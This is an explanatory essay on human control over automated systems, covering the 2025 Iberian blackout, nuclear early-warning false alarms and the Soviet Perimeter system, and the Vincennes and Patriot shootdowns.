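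The panel found support for both accounts. Many protection settings did not meet the requirements or did not suit the needs of the system. But Spain also allowed its 400 kV grid to run as high as 435 kV, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before plants disconnected. The panel left liability to national authorities. Austrian and Hungarian experts from unaffected grids led it, but its members included a representative of Red Eléctrica and three from the Spanish regulator, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025) reported that several Spanish companies had been slow to supply good data. At that stage, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, the panel could not establish what had caused most of the early trips.

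The political argument was about energy sources. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) describes doubts about Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants, and says the government rejected claims that these had made the grid vulnerable. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, told reporters that the problem was voltage control, not renewables (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, 2026). This fits the findings, although operating rules had let renewable plants leave voltage control to others while their share of generation grew.

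Thousands of rooftop solar inverters also disconnected as the voltage rose, and grid operators mostly could not see or control them. Each inverter controls very little power, but together they removed enough generation to worsen the imbalance. The panel recommended automatic voltage control, emergency plans that can cope with fast voltage changes, and changes to protection settings, including those of small units.

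### Data centres that disconnect themselves

Large customers' automatic protection can now disturb the grid as well. In July 2024 a fault on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips, and about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand switched to backup power almost at once. NERC's review, published in January 2025, found that the grid operators had not disconnected any of it. Some of the sites' equipment counted the dips and transferred to backup after three within a minute, a sensible rule for protecting computers. Because many sites reacted the same way, the grid suddenly had too much generation. Its voltage rose, and operators had to bring it down. The equipment did not switch back by itself, so staff had to reconnect the sites by hand.

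## Nuclear warning computers and the Soviet Perimeter system

Grid operators can reconnect a line that a relay has wrongly tripped, but nobody can recall a launched ballistic missile. Officially, at least, the United States and the Soviet Union left the decision to fire with people. Their warning computers only collected and displayed data, so they rank as advisory systems on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But they came to determine how many minutes the decision could take and what the person making it could know.

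### Seven minutes for the president

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the first enemy warhead lands. It is meant to get land-based missiles out of their silos before the attack destroys them. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) gives a timeline for an American launch in response to Russian land-based missiles. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the American Minuteman missile, spent decades arguing against launch on warning.

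| Minutes after Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the rockets' heat |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are |
| 4–9 | Staff contact the president and any advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | An officer briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president proves his identity and the Pentagon sends the order |
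| 20–22 | Crews check the order and send the launch signals |
| 22–27 | Missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land |

The time for deliberation is what remains of the flight after the other steps:

$$t_{\text{decide}} = t_{\text{flight}} - t_{\text{before}} - t_{\text{after}}$$

The steps before the president's decision take 10 minutes, and the steps after it take another 10. If the first warhead lands at minute 27, the president has 7 minutes to decide, though Blair estimates roughly 6 in practice. Any delay in reaching the president shortens that time.

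Missiles fired from submarines off the American coast arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. If the other steps still took 20 minutes, the last American missiles would leave 5 to 10 minutes too late even if the president decided instantly. Staff could presumably shorten those steps, but only so far. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes a 1981 Pentagon study in which submarine missiles began to hit command posts 3.5 minutes after the first one left the water. The analysts found no combination of equipment and procedures that would allow time to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order.

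### How the deadline arose

Bombers had allowed leaders to react early without committing to an attack. Under a procedure that President Eisenhower approved in 1958, they could take off on a warning and circle near the Arctic until they were ordered to attack or return, according to the National Security Archive (2001). Missiles could not wait in flight for an order, and in 1960 planners at the National Security Council doubted that the United States should ever fire them based on a warning system alone.

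At first the question was largely theoretical. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of radars built in the early 1960s, gave about 15 minutes' notice of an attack, and the first liquid-fuelled missiles could take that long to launch. Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile that the Air Force began to deploy in 1962, could leave its silo within seconds. From the early 1970s, satellites extended the notice to nearly 30 minutes.

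Better sensors warned the president of an attack earlier but, in effect, left less time to decide how to respond. When there was no way to save the missiles, a president could wait until the attack was over and take hours to choose a response. Once warning came early enough to launch the missiles before they were hit, waiting meant losing them, so the president had to decide before the enemy's missiles arrived.

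The United States adopted launch on warning gradually. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, angrily told an Air Force general that the country would never launch on warning while he was in office. In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, wrote that firing on warning was the best military answer to one kind of Soviet attack but was politically unacceptable. They expected the objections to weaken. In May 1970 the American arms negotiator assured his Soviet counterparts that the current defense secretary hoped no administration would adopt the strategy. Blair recalls practising it about a hundred times as a launch officer between 1972 and 1974. It entered the official war plan on 1 October 1979 as an option for Minuteman missiles alone, and planners added bombers and submarines during the 1980s.

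Supporters of launch on warning valued its effect on Soviet planners. Harold Brown, later President Carter's defense secretary, argued in 1970 that the possibility of such a launch would make an attack on the silos risky and unattractive. On this view, the United States needed the ability to launch on warning but never had to promise to use it, and some vagueness helped. Critics included people who were very worried about Soviet missiles. Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran of several administrations, thought that launching on warning in a crisis would be "inexcusably dangerous". William Odom, an officer on Carter's White House staff, pointed out in 1979 that the option aimed many of its missiles at Soviet silos that would already be empty.

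Both sides accepted that American submarines would survive and could strike back later, so launch on warning was never the only way to retaliate. The case for launching quickly was stronger if the chain of command was likely to collapse under attack, because nobody would be left to order the submarines to respond. Blair, who thought it would collapse within hours at most, concluded that the government should build a command system that could survive. Under presidential guidance issued in 2013 and still in force when he wrote, the Pentagon was to rely less on launch on warning but keep it available.

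General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, described the result as a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". The president kept the sole right to decide, but had about six minutes to do so and relied almost entirely on the warning system for information, so had little real control.

### The moon over Norway

The first well-known false alarm came on 5 October 1960, soon after the new warning radar at Thule, Greenland, began operating. The system reported a missile attack from the direction of the Soviet Union after the radar picked up echoes from the moon rising over Norway. Radar measures distance by timing an echo, and one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return. In that time the radar had sent out many more pulses, and the computer apparently matched the echo to a recent pulse, which placed the moon a few thousand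 miles away.

The Air Force acknowledged the cause that December. The more dramatic details come from later accounts, including a 1961 magazine article. In these accounts, the computers rated the attack as 99.9% certain, and Air Marshal Roy Slemon, the Canadian deputy commander of the joint US-Canadian air defence command, NORAD, asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was in New York for the United Nations, which made an attack that day very unlikely. Officers seem to have dismissed the warning within minutes, though the exact time is uncertain. If Slemon did ask about Khrushchev, his question shows how useful it was to have information that the radar could not provide.

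### Exercise data on the live system

By the late 1970s, false indications were common. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, records 3,703 routine conferences among the command posts between January 1979 and June 1980. Staff held another 147 to assess possible threats to North America, nearly two a week. Only four incidents led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference that brought in senior officers. No alarm had ever reached the third stage, which includes the president.

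One of the four was on 9 November 1979, when displays showed a mass attack. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, GAO, someone had accidentally fed test data into the live warning computers. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no confirmation of an attack. Newspapers at the time reported that the alert lasted about six minutes, during which fighters took off. Blair writes that in the two most frightening alarms, which he does not name, crews took eight minutes to cancel a warning they had to resolve in three, and the military fired them on the spot. The 1979 alarm is a likely candidate, but his figure and the newspapers' may cover different intervals.

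The best-known story about the false alarms of this period is less reliable. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, supposedly woke to a call reporting a huge Soviet attack and was about to ring the president when he learned in a second call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's 2001 account dates this to 1980, gives the number of missiles as 2,200 and attributes the alarm to an exercise tape. A 2012 post on the archive's blog, Unredacted, dates it to 9 November 1979 and quotes the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director, in which a 3 a.m. call reported some 250 missiles. But the alarm caused by exercise data came in mid-morning, Washington time, and the June 1980 alarm, which did begin in the middle of the night, had a different cause. Brzezinski may well have received a frightening call, but the story as usually told seems to combine several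 incidents.

Odom's experience is better documented. The Pentagon called him to report a submarine missile launch off Oregon, and he told Brzezinski afterwards that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*). His account fits another of the four incidents, on 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, mistook a falling rocket body for a missile.

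### A faulty chip, June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller nonetheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon afterwards the Pentagon's display showed submarine missiles. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off.

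Within minutes, all four command posts concluded that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and each command post had a different picture. Three days later, NORAD recreated the conditions to find the fault and set off the false warning again, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. The GAO lists a threat assessment conference for this repeat, but the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, reports that staff contained the warning before that stage, and Hart and Goldwater do not list a conference for it.

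The fault was in a communications device that NORAD used to send warnings to other command posts. To check the lines, NORAD continuously sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. A failing chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could not see that it was reporting an attack.

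Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country depended on computers but "we are not controlled by them", because trained people had judged the data at every step. This was a fair description of how a nuclear launch would be decided, but it was less accurate for the bombers. SAC's standing instruction was to alert the crews on any indication of attack, so a warning on a display could lead bomber crews to start their engines even after NORAD had told SAC that it saw nothing. After June, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors before alerting the crews.

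The random twos were easier to recognize as an error than the exercise data of November 1979, which was designed to look like an attack. In both cases people could check the processed warning against the sensors. The system's designers had made this possible by using two independent kinds of sensor, satellites that detect heat and radars that track objects. In the 1970s, the contractor McDonnell Douglas judged the chance that both would raise the same false alarm at once to be infinitesimal. That may have been right about the sensors, but the errors of 1979 and 1980 arose later, in equipment that handled the combined data.

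NORAD moved software testing to a separate site that cost $16 million, changed the format of the test messages and installed a display of outgoing warnings. In a memo to Carter, Harold Brown warned that another false alert was possible but relied on "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis (National Security Archive, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012). The GAO had criticised the computers since 1978, but the Air Force had accepted them in September 1979 without acting effectively on the GAO's recommendations (GAO). In 1985 GAO officials testified that false events were still occurring (GAO).

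### Petrov's judgement

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow when the computers reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. The computers gave the warning their highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm before ground radars could have detected an approaching missile. The radars later showed nothing. Investigators traced the error to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites had misidentified as rocket flames.

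Petrov said later that he had doubted the Americans would start a war with five missiles, that he distrusted a system recently put into service, and that he thought the odds that the attack was real were about fifty-fifty. Soviet secrecy kept the story from the public until the 1990s, so most of the details rest on his recollections and those of a few colleagues. Claims that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war go beyond the evidence. He had no power to launch anything, and Russia's mission to the United Nations has insisted that no decision could have rested on a single source of data. It is unknown what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the warning.

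His reasoning, like the question about Khrushchev, relied on how unlikely an attack was in the first place. If serious false alarms occur at a rate $f$ and real attacks at a rate $a$, and the system catches every real attack, then the chance that a given alarm is real is

$$P = \frac{a}{a+f}$$

Suppose there are two serious false alarms a year and one attack in 200 years. Then $P$, the probability that an alarm is real, is 0.005/2.005, or about 1 in 400, and an officer who dismisses the alarm is almost certainly right. In a week of crisis when an attack has a 5% chance, the chance of a false alarm is still about 3.8%, so $P$ rises to roughly 57%, although the computers are no less reliable. These rates are invented, but they show why a good record of catching false alarms in peacetime offers limited reassurance about a crisis. The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 came at a tense time.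 Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and NATO was about to deploy new missiles in Europe.

### The Soviet answer to a surprise attack

Those new missiles worsened an old fear in Moscow that a short-range strike could kill the leadership and leave nobody to order retaliation, however many Soviet missiles survived. American planners had the same fear. According to Blair, every president from Eisenhower to Reagan allowed senior commanders to order a nuclear attack if an enemy had struck and communications with the leadership had failed, and President Clinton ended the practice in about 1993. Until 1991, the United States also had command rockets that could broadcast launch orders. The Soviet Union combined delegation, sensors and rockets in a single system, Perimeter.

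Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student paper based mainly on the journalist David Hoffman's 2009 history of the arms race, describes three conditions for retaliation:

1. The leadership has given permission in advance.
2. Sensors for light, ground shock, radioactivity and air pressure indicate nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system has lost contact with the political and military leaders.

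If all three conditions held, three duty officers in a deep spherical bunker would decide whether to fire the command rockets. These would broadcast launch orders as they flew across the country, and the surviving missiles would launch even if their crews were dead. On 13 November 1984, a rocket took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, and about 40 minutes later an intercontinental missile launched from a silo in Kazakhstan. *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes this as the first operational test of Perimeter, which entered service in 1985.

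Requiring all three conditions makes an accidental launch less likely than relying on one sensor would, as long as the conditions fail independently. In a crisis they might not, because the leaders would already have met the first condition by switching the system on, and one large explosion in Moscow might produce alarming sensor readings and cut communications at once.

Perimeter also bypassed the launch crews. Beudot reports that in Soviet exercises many officers who received a launch order tried to ring headquarters to confirm it, and he counts removing such confusion as one of the system's advantages. But those calls were also a check, as Petrov's doubts had been. With Perimeter, a few officers in a bunker could launch missiles that would otherwise have needed action by hundreds of others.

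Perimeter was designed deliberately, whereas launch on warning entered American plans gradually over about 20 years. Engineers specified in advance what Perimeter could do and under which conditions, and Soviet leaders could withhold permission until a crisis. The public had no say, and even most people inside the Soviet system did not know about it, but someone had at least considered the whole transfer of authority before it happened.

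### Was there a person in the loop?

Blair made the first details of Perimeter public in 1993. According to Smith, people had generally understood that an officer in a bunker had to approve the final step. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on the system, defended that account. He regarded the crew as a "last layer of sanity" and thought they might refuse to fire, since there would be little point once half the globe was destroyed.

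Former Soviet officials gave conflicting accounts of Perimeter. John Hines and colleagues interviewed them for the Pentagon, mostly in the early 1990s, and the National Security Archive published the interviews in 2009. Some described a system that could launch automatically when its sensors detected an attack. Others recalled that the General Staff had rejected a fully automatic version, and some doubted whether Perimeter was ever fully deployed. Smith concluded from the interviews that the system might have needed no human at all.

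The accounts of Perimeter are easier to reconcile if engineers proposed a fully automatic design and the military built a version with a duty crew. This seems the most likely explanation. Hoffman reached the same conclusion, and Yarynich had direct experience of the system. The evidence is still thin, because it consists largely of the memories of a few officials, some of whom may have confused what the designers wanted with what they delivered. No declassified Soviet document has settled the question.

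Perimeter had a human crew, but it is unclear how much control they had. The officers would have had more time to decide than the American president, because they would not have been trying to launch before incoming warheads landed, but they would have had much less information. Cut off from Moscow, they would have known little beyond what the sensors showed and would have had nobody to call. Hoffman thought that a well-drilled crew would "naturally push the button" once the checklist was complete, while Yarynich thought that they might not. No exercise could show which of them was right, because the officers would know that the attack was not real.

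### A reason to wait

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a Russian writer on rocketry, argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. A Soviet leader with an uncertain warning had to weigh the risk of starting a war by mistake against the risk of dying before he could respond. He could instead switch on Perimeter and wait, because retaliation would follow without him if the warning was real but not if it was false. Smith reports that Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who interviewed both men for *Wired* in 2009, concluded that the system was meant to restrain an overeager leader in a crisis.

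Perimeter would make leaders less likely to fire early if they trusted the machine and cared mainly about guaranteeing retaliation. A general who wanted to destroy American missiles before they left their silos would still have a reason to do so. The argument also assumes that the Soviet Union had been ready to launch on warning. Beudot says that it was, and Blair thought the practice was central to Soviet plans. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argued in 2019 that the Soviet Union had no such posture. If he is right, there was less risk of an early launch for Perimeter to reduce.

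Whatever its purpose, Perimeter did not remove the short deadline for deciding whether to retaliate. In January 1995, ten years after Perimeter entered service, Russian radars detected a Norwegian scientific rocket, and warning officers still brought the ambiguous launch to President Boris Yeltsin within minutes. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. His decision not to retaliate is weak evidence about Perimeter's effect because there are simpler explanations, including that there was only one rocket and it was flying away from Russia.

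Smith raises the opposite objection, that a threat cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it, and cites *Dr Strangelove*, the 1964 film in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine without announcing it. Thompson found that neither George Shultz, a former secretary of state, nor James Woolsey, a former CIA director, knew of Perimeter. An American planner could have continued to believe throughout the 1980s that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation.

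Secrecy is a strong objection to Perimeter as a deterrent but hardly affects its use to reassure Soviet leaders, since only they needed to know about it. The secrecy is therefore some evidence for Yarynich's explanation, though the Soviet military kept almost everything secret. It was also dangerous, because an enemy planning a limited strike on Moscow, hoping the war would end there, would not have known that the strike might trigger the launch of most of the Soviet arsenal.

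### Perimeter today

In December 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, commander of Russia's missile forces, told a newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, said in 2018 that it still worked and that engineers had improved it. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel with President Trump, who then announced he was moving two nuclear submarines. Such remarks have an obvious propaganda purpose, and they leave unclear whether the system still has a duty crew or whether the leadership still keeps it switched off in peacetime.

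Several other nuclear states have publicly committed to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In its *Nuclear Posture Review* of October 2022, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the following month Congress made it US policy to require positive human action in carrying out such a decision. Russia joined neither the three-country statement nor the one with China. None of these commitments includes a way to check compliance.

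Commitments to keep humans in control of nuclear launches would rule out the fully automatic system that some Soviet engineers apparently proposed. They would probably allow a version of Perimeter with three officers in a bunker, and they do allow launch on warning, since a president who accepts a computer's warning after six minutes has still made the decision. The requirement for human involvement in informing the president is harder to meet, because the exercise data and the faulty chip caused false warnings at that stage. To meet it, a government would have to ensure that someone could still check the warning against the sensors before the president had to act.

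## Air and missile defence: the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

An American president would have about six minutes to respond to a nuclear warning, but a warship's crew may have less than two to stop a missile that skims the sea. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is close. If the ship's radar stands $h_r$ metres above the water and the missile flies at $h_m$ metres, the radar can first detect it at a distance, in kilometres, of about

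$$d \approx 4.1\left(\sqrt{h_r} + \sqrt{h_m}\right)$$

A radar 16 metres above the surface can first detect a missile flying at 4 metres when it is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missile covers that distance in about 82 seconds. In that time the crew must decide that the contact is hostile and launch an interceptor early enough to reach it. If several missiles arrive together, the crew must deal with all of them in the same time. In the early 1980s the US armed forces fielded two systems that gave computers much of this work: Aegis, on Navy cruisers, and Patriot, the Army's truck-mounted equivalent.

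Aegis crews write rules in advance, called doctrine statements, that set which contacts the computer should treat as threats and how far it may act against them. In most settings, someone on board must approve a launch. In the most automatic setting, Auto-Special, the ship fires at any contact that meets the rules unless the crew stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it, which is level 6.

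### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

In the summer of 1988 US warships were protecting merchant ships in the Persian Gulf from Iran, which was at war with Iraq. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake the year before, and the Navy had since told its captains that they could fire without waiting to be shot at. On the morning of 3 July the cruiser USS Vincennes was firing on Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used. The times below come from Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

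| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | The ship's radar detects the aircraft at 900 feet |
| 06:50 | 40 | The crew starts warnings on the civilian distress frequency, and an operator reports an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | The captain tells his superiors he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away, and they agree |
| 06:52 | 20 | The captain holds his fire |
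| 06:53 | 15–16 | A nearby frigate, USS Sides, sends the last warning, and a petty officer soon reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | about 10 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | about 9 | Two missiles launch |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

All 290 people on board died. Captain William Rogers had held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because it was not emitting radar signals that an attacker might use. He turned the firing key himself, so Aegis did not fire on its own.

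### What the ship recorded

The inquiry sent the ship's data tapes to a Navy laboratory, which reconstructed the aircraft's track and which buttons each operator had pressed. The tapes contradicted much of what Rogers had heard.

| | On the tapes | Reported to the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout | Falling rapidly |
| Identification code | Civilian | One that Iranian F-14s used |
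| Route | Inside a civilian corridor 20 miles wide | Veering off it to attack |

The military code came from the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a radio signal that prompts an aircraft's transponder to reply. The operator had set his equipment to listen for replies from the distance of Bandar Abbas, and that setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away unless he moved it by hand. The atmosphere was carrying signals unusually far that day, and he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The code appeared only once, but he announced the airliner as an F-14, and that label stayed with the track.

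The altitude error is harder to explain, because the petty officer who reported the descent had a readout that showed a climb. Medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone who is sure of what is happening rejects or misperceives data that do not fit. The senior air-defence officer beside Rogers could have checked his own readout, but he passed the report on because, he said, "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers's screen was set to show the gunboats.

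The data on the Vincennes were therefore more accurate than the crew's reading of them, and the officers trusted their colleagues too much, not the computer. The Navy had feared for the reputation of Aegis, and Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported from leaks that the sailors had been blamed. That verdict slightly understated the equipment's faults, because the large screens that the captain and his officers watched could not show altitude as it changed. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, maintained that Aegis had performed as designed, but he also recommended that the Navy redesign its displays to separate crucial information from the rest.

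A more automatic setting would not necessarily have saved the airliner. Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. A rule to fire on any aircraft from Bandar Abbas that came within ten miles and ignored warnings would also have shot down flight 655. Exempting climbing aircraft with civilian codes would have spared it, but would also have spared an attacker that imitated an airliner's climb and code.

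### Disputes over the inquiry

The officers who endorsed Fogarty's report disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Crowe thought that without the F-14 report the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers would probably still have fired. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". If Crowe was right, the rules mattered as much as the crew's mistakes. Local instructions classed every track that began in Iran as an assumed enemy, so an airliner had to show that it was harmless. Crist ordered the instructions corrected.

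Outside critics objected that the inquiry concentrated on those few minutes. Crowe had mainly blamed Iran, partly because its gunboats had started the fight, but ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) reports that the cruiser was pursuing them in Iranian territorial waters. If Rogers had kept his distance, he would have had more attention to spare for the aircraft. David Carlson, who commanded the Sides and had judged the aircraft to be no threat, wrote in 1989 that the Vincennes had a reputation for aggression. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* cites the International Civil Aviation Organization as finding that the crew sent its radio warnings on the wrong frequency and addressed them to an Iranian F-14. Fogarty's account only partly supports this, since it counts five warnings on the military frequency and four on the civilian one.

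The Pentagon's first statements had also been badly wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had said that the aircraft was diving and outside its corridor. Those statements repeated what the crew believed, and without the tapes the crew's version might have stood.

### How Patriot crews came to trust automatic mode

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began studying Patriot in the late 1970s. A contractor's engineer told him that the rules for its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Safeguard's computers could run most of the battle because little else at that altitude could be mistaken for a warhead. Patriot works lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft. Hawley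 and his colleagues judged its rules too "brittle", meaning unreliable in ambiguous cases, to use against aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode.

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for an operator to control each step. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army was convinced that Patriot had succeeded, but others disagreed, and *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the long argument that followed. In one undisputed failure, on 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not engage a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers, because the battery's clock had drifted by a third of a second after 100 hours of continuous running.

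In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army against relying on automatic mode, but the people developing the system and its training did not act on it. Instead the Army shortened training and staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers. The remaining training was largely rote drills. Operators could still veto a launch, but they had little practice in recognising when they should. A senior officer investigating the 2003 shootdowns read the paper 12 years after it was written.

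### The Tornado

On 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The soldiers therefore believed it was heading for them, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

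The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, describes several failures that had to coincide:

- The programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide instead of those that Iraq was likely to have, and a Tornado descending to land met them.
- The Tornado's IFF did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not show.
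- The battery could check the encrypted IFF code but had not loaded the unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft also used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its only contact with headquarters was by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The crew, which FlightGlobal reported was newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks, had about a minute to decide. The British board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting would have been fatal if the track had been a real missile, and the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. The board describes the crew as launching the Patriot, while Hawley traces the shootdown to the Army's faith in automatic mode. The distinction between approving a launch and failing to veto it probably made little difference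 to soldiers who had a minute to respond to a warning symbol and no other source to check it against.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

The next day a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, records that the attackers took the battery for an enemy one. Nobody died in the attack, which the Patriot's tracking error had prompted.

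Commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor, a new type with its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and instead hit a US Navy F/A-18. It killed the pilot, Nathan White, who according to The Register (2004) was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

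The precaution had removed the gap between getting ready and firing. Similarly, when 737 MAX pilots used the trim switches to correct MCAS, they allowed it to act again. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board knew by then that the track was false.

### How rare mistakes became a large share of the shots

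Patriot also did what the Army had sent it to do. The Defense Science Board judged that it had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. Two of its 11 engagements, however, hit friendly aircraft. If $N$ friendly flights each run a small risk $q$ of a mistaken shot, and there are $M$ real missiles, the expected share of shots at friends is roughly

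$$\frac{Nq}{Nq + M}$$

The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. If the risk $q$ of a Patriot shooting down a friendly aircraft was 1 in 20,000 per sortie, and there were nine real missiles, friendly aircraft would make up about 19% of the targets, close to the 2 in 11 that occurred. With a tenth as many flights and the same computers and crews, the share would have been about 2%. Many sorties never came near a Patriot, so the risk to those that did was higher than $q$. The calculation still shows why rules suited to Safeguard, which had almost no friendly traffic to shoot at, were dangerous over Kuwait. The Defense Science Board wrote that the largely automatic protocol would be needed in a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to the conditions of 2003.

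### Opposite errors

People on the Vincennes overrode good data, so an instruction to trust the computer might have saved flight 655. But the Army had given its Patriot crews much the same instruction before they accepted bad data and shot down the Tornado. Crews needed some way to check a particular claim in the time they had. The officers on the Vincennes did not use the altitude readout within arm's reach. The battery in Kuwait had been cut off from most of its sources of information, which the Defense Science Board found was common enough that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

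Both problems can occur in one accident. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines these shootdowns alongside that of a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, which killed 176 people. Iranian investigators said that the missile crew had moved their launcher without realigning its radar, so the airliner appeared to be coming from the wrong direction, and that the operator fired after failing to reach his commanders.

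### What changed

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the defense secretary announced new displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators but no disciplinary action. After a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast to get that approval, so restoring human control nearly disabled the weapon. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign, and luckily no more missiles came.

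The Army later added people to review engagement decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley, writing in 2017, considered these changes incomplete. Courses were not much longer than before, soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and in tests of new software crews still made mistakes like those of 2003 when events did not follow the script. He wanted to keep automatic mode, because operators who insist on approving every shot could fail against a large attack.

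US policy makes a similar allowance. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the directive's special senior review if an operator supervises them, which covers the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot. The exemption relies on the supervisor being able to step in. Patriot had long operated under an earlier requirement for "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, people counted it as met if there was "a warm body" at the controls, and an undertrained crew made Patriot "a de facto fully automated system".

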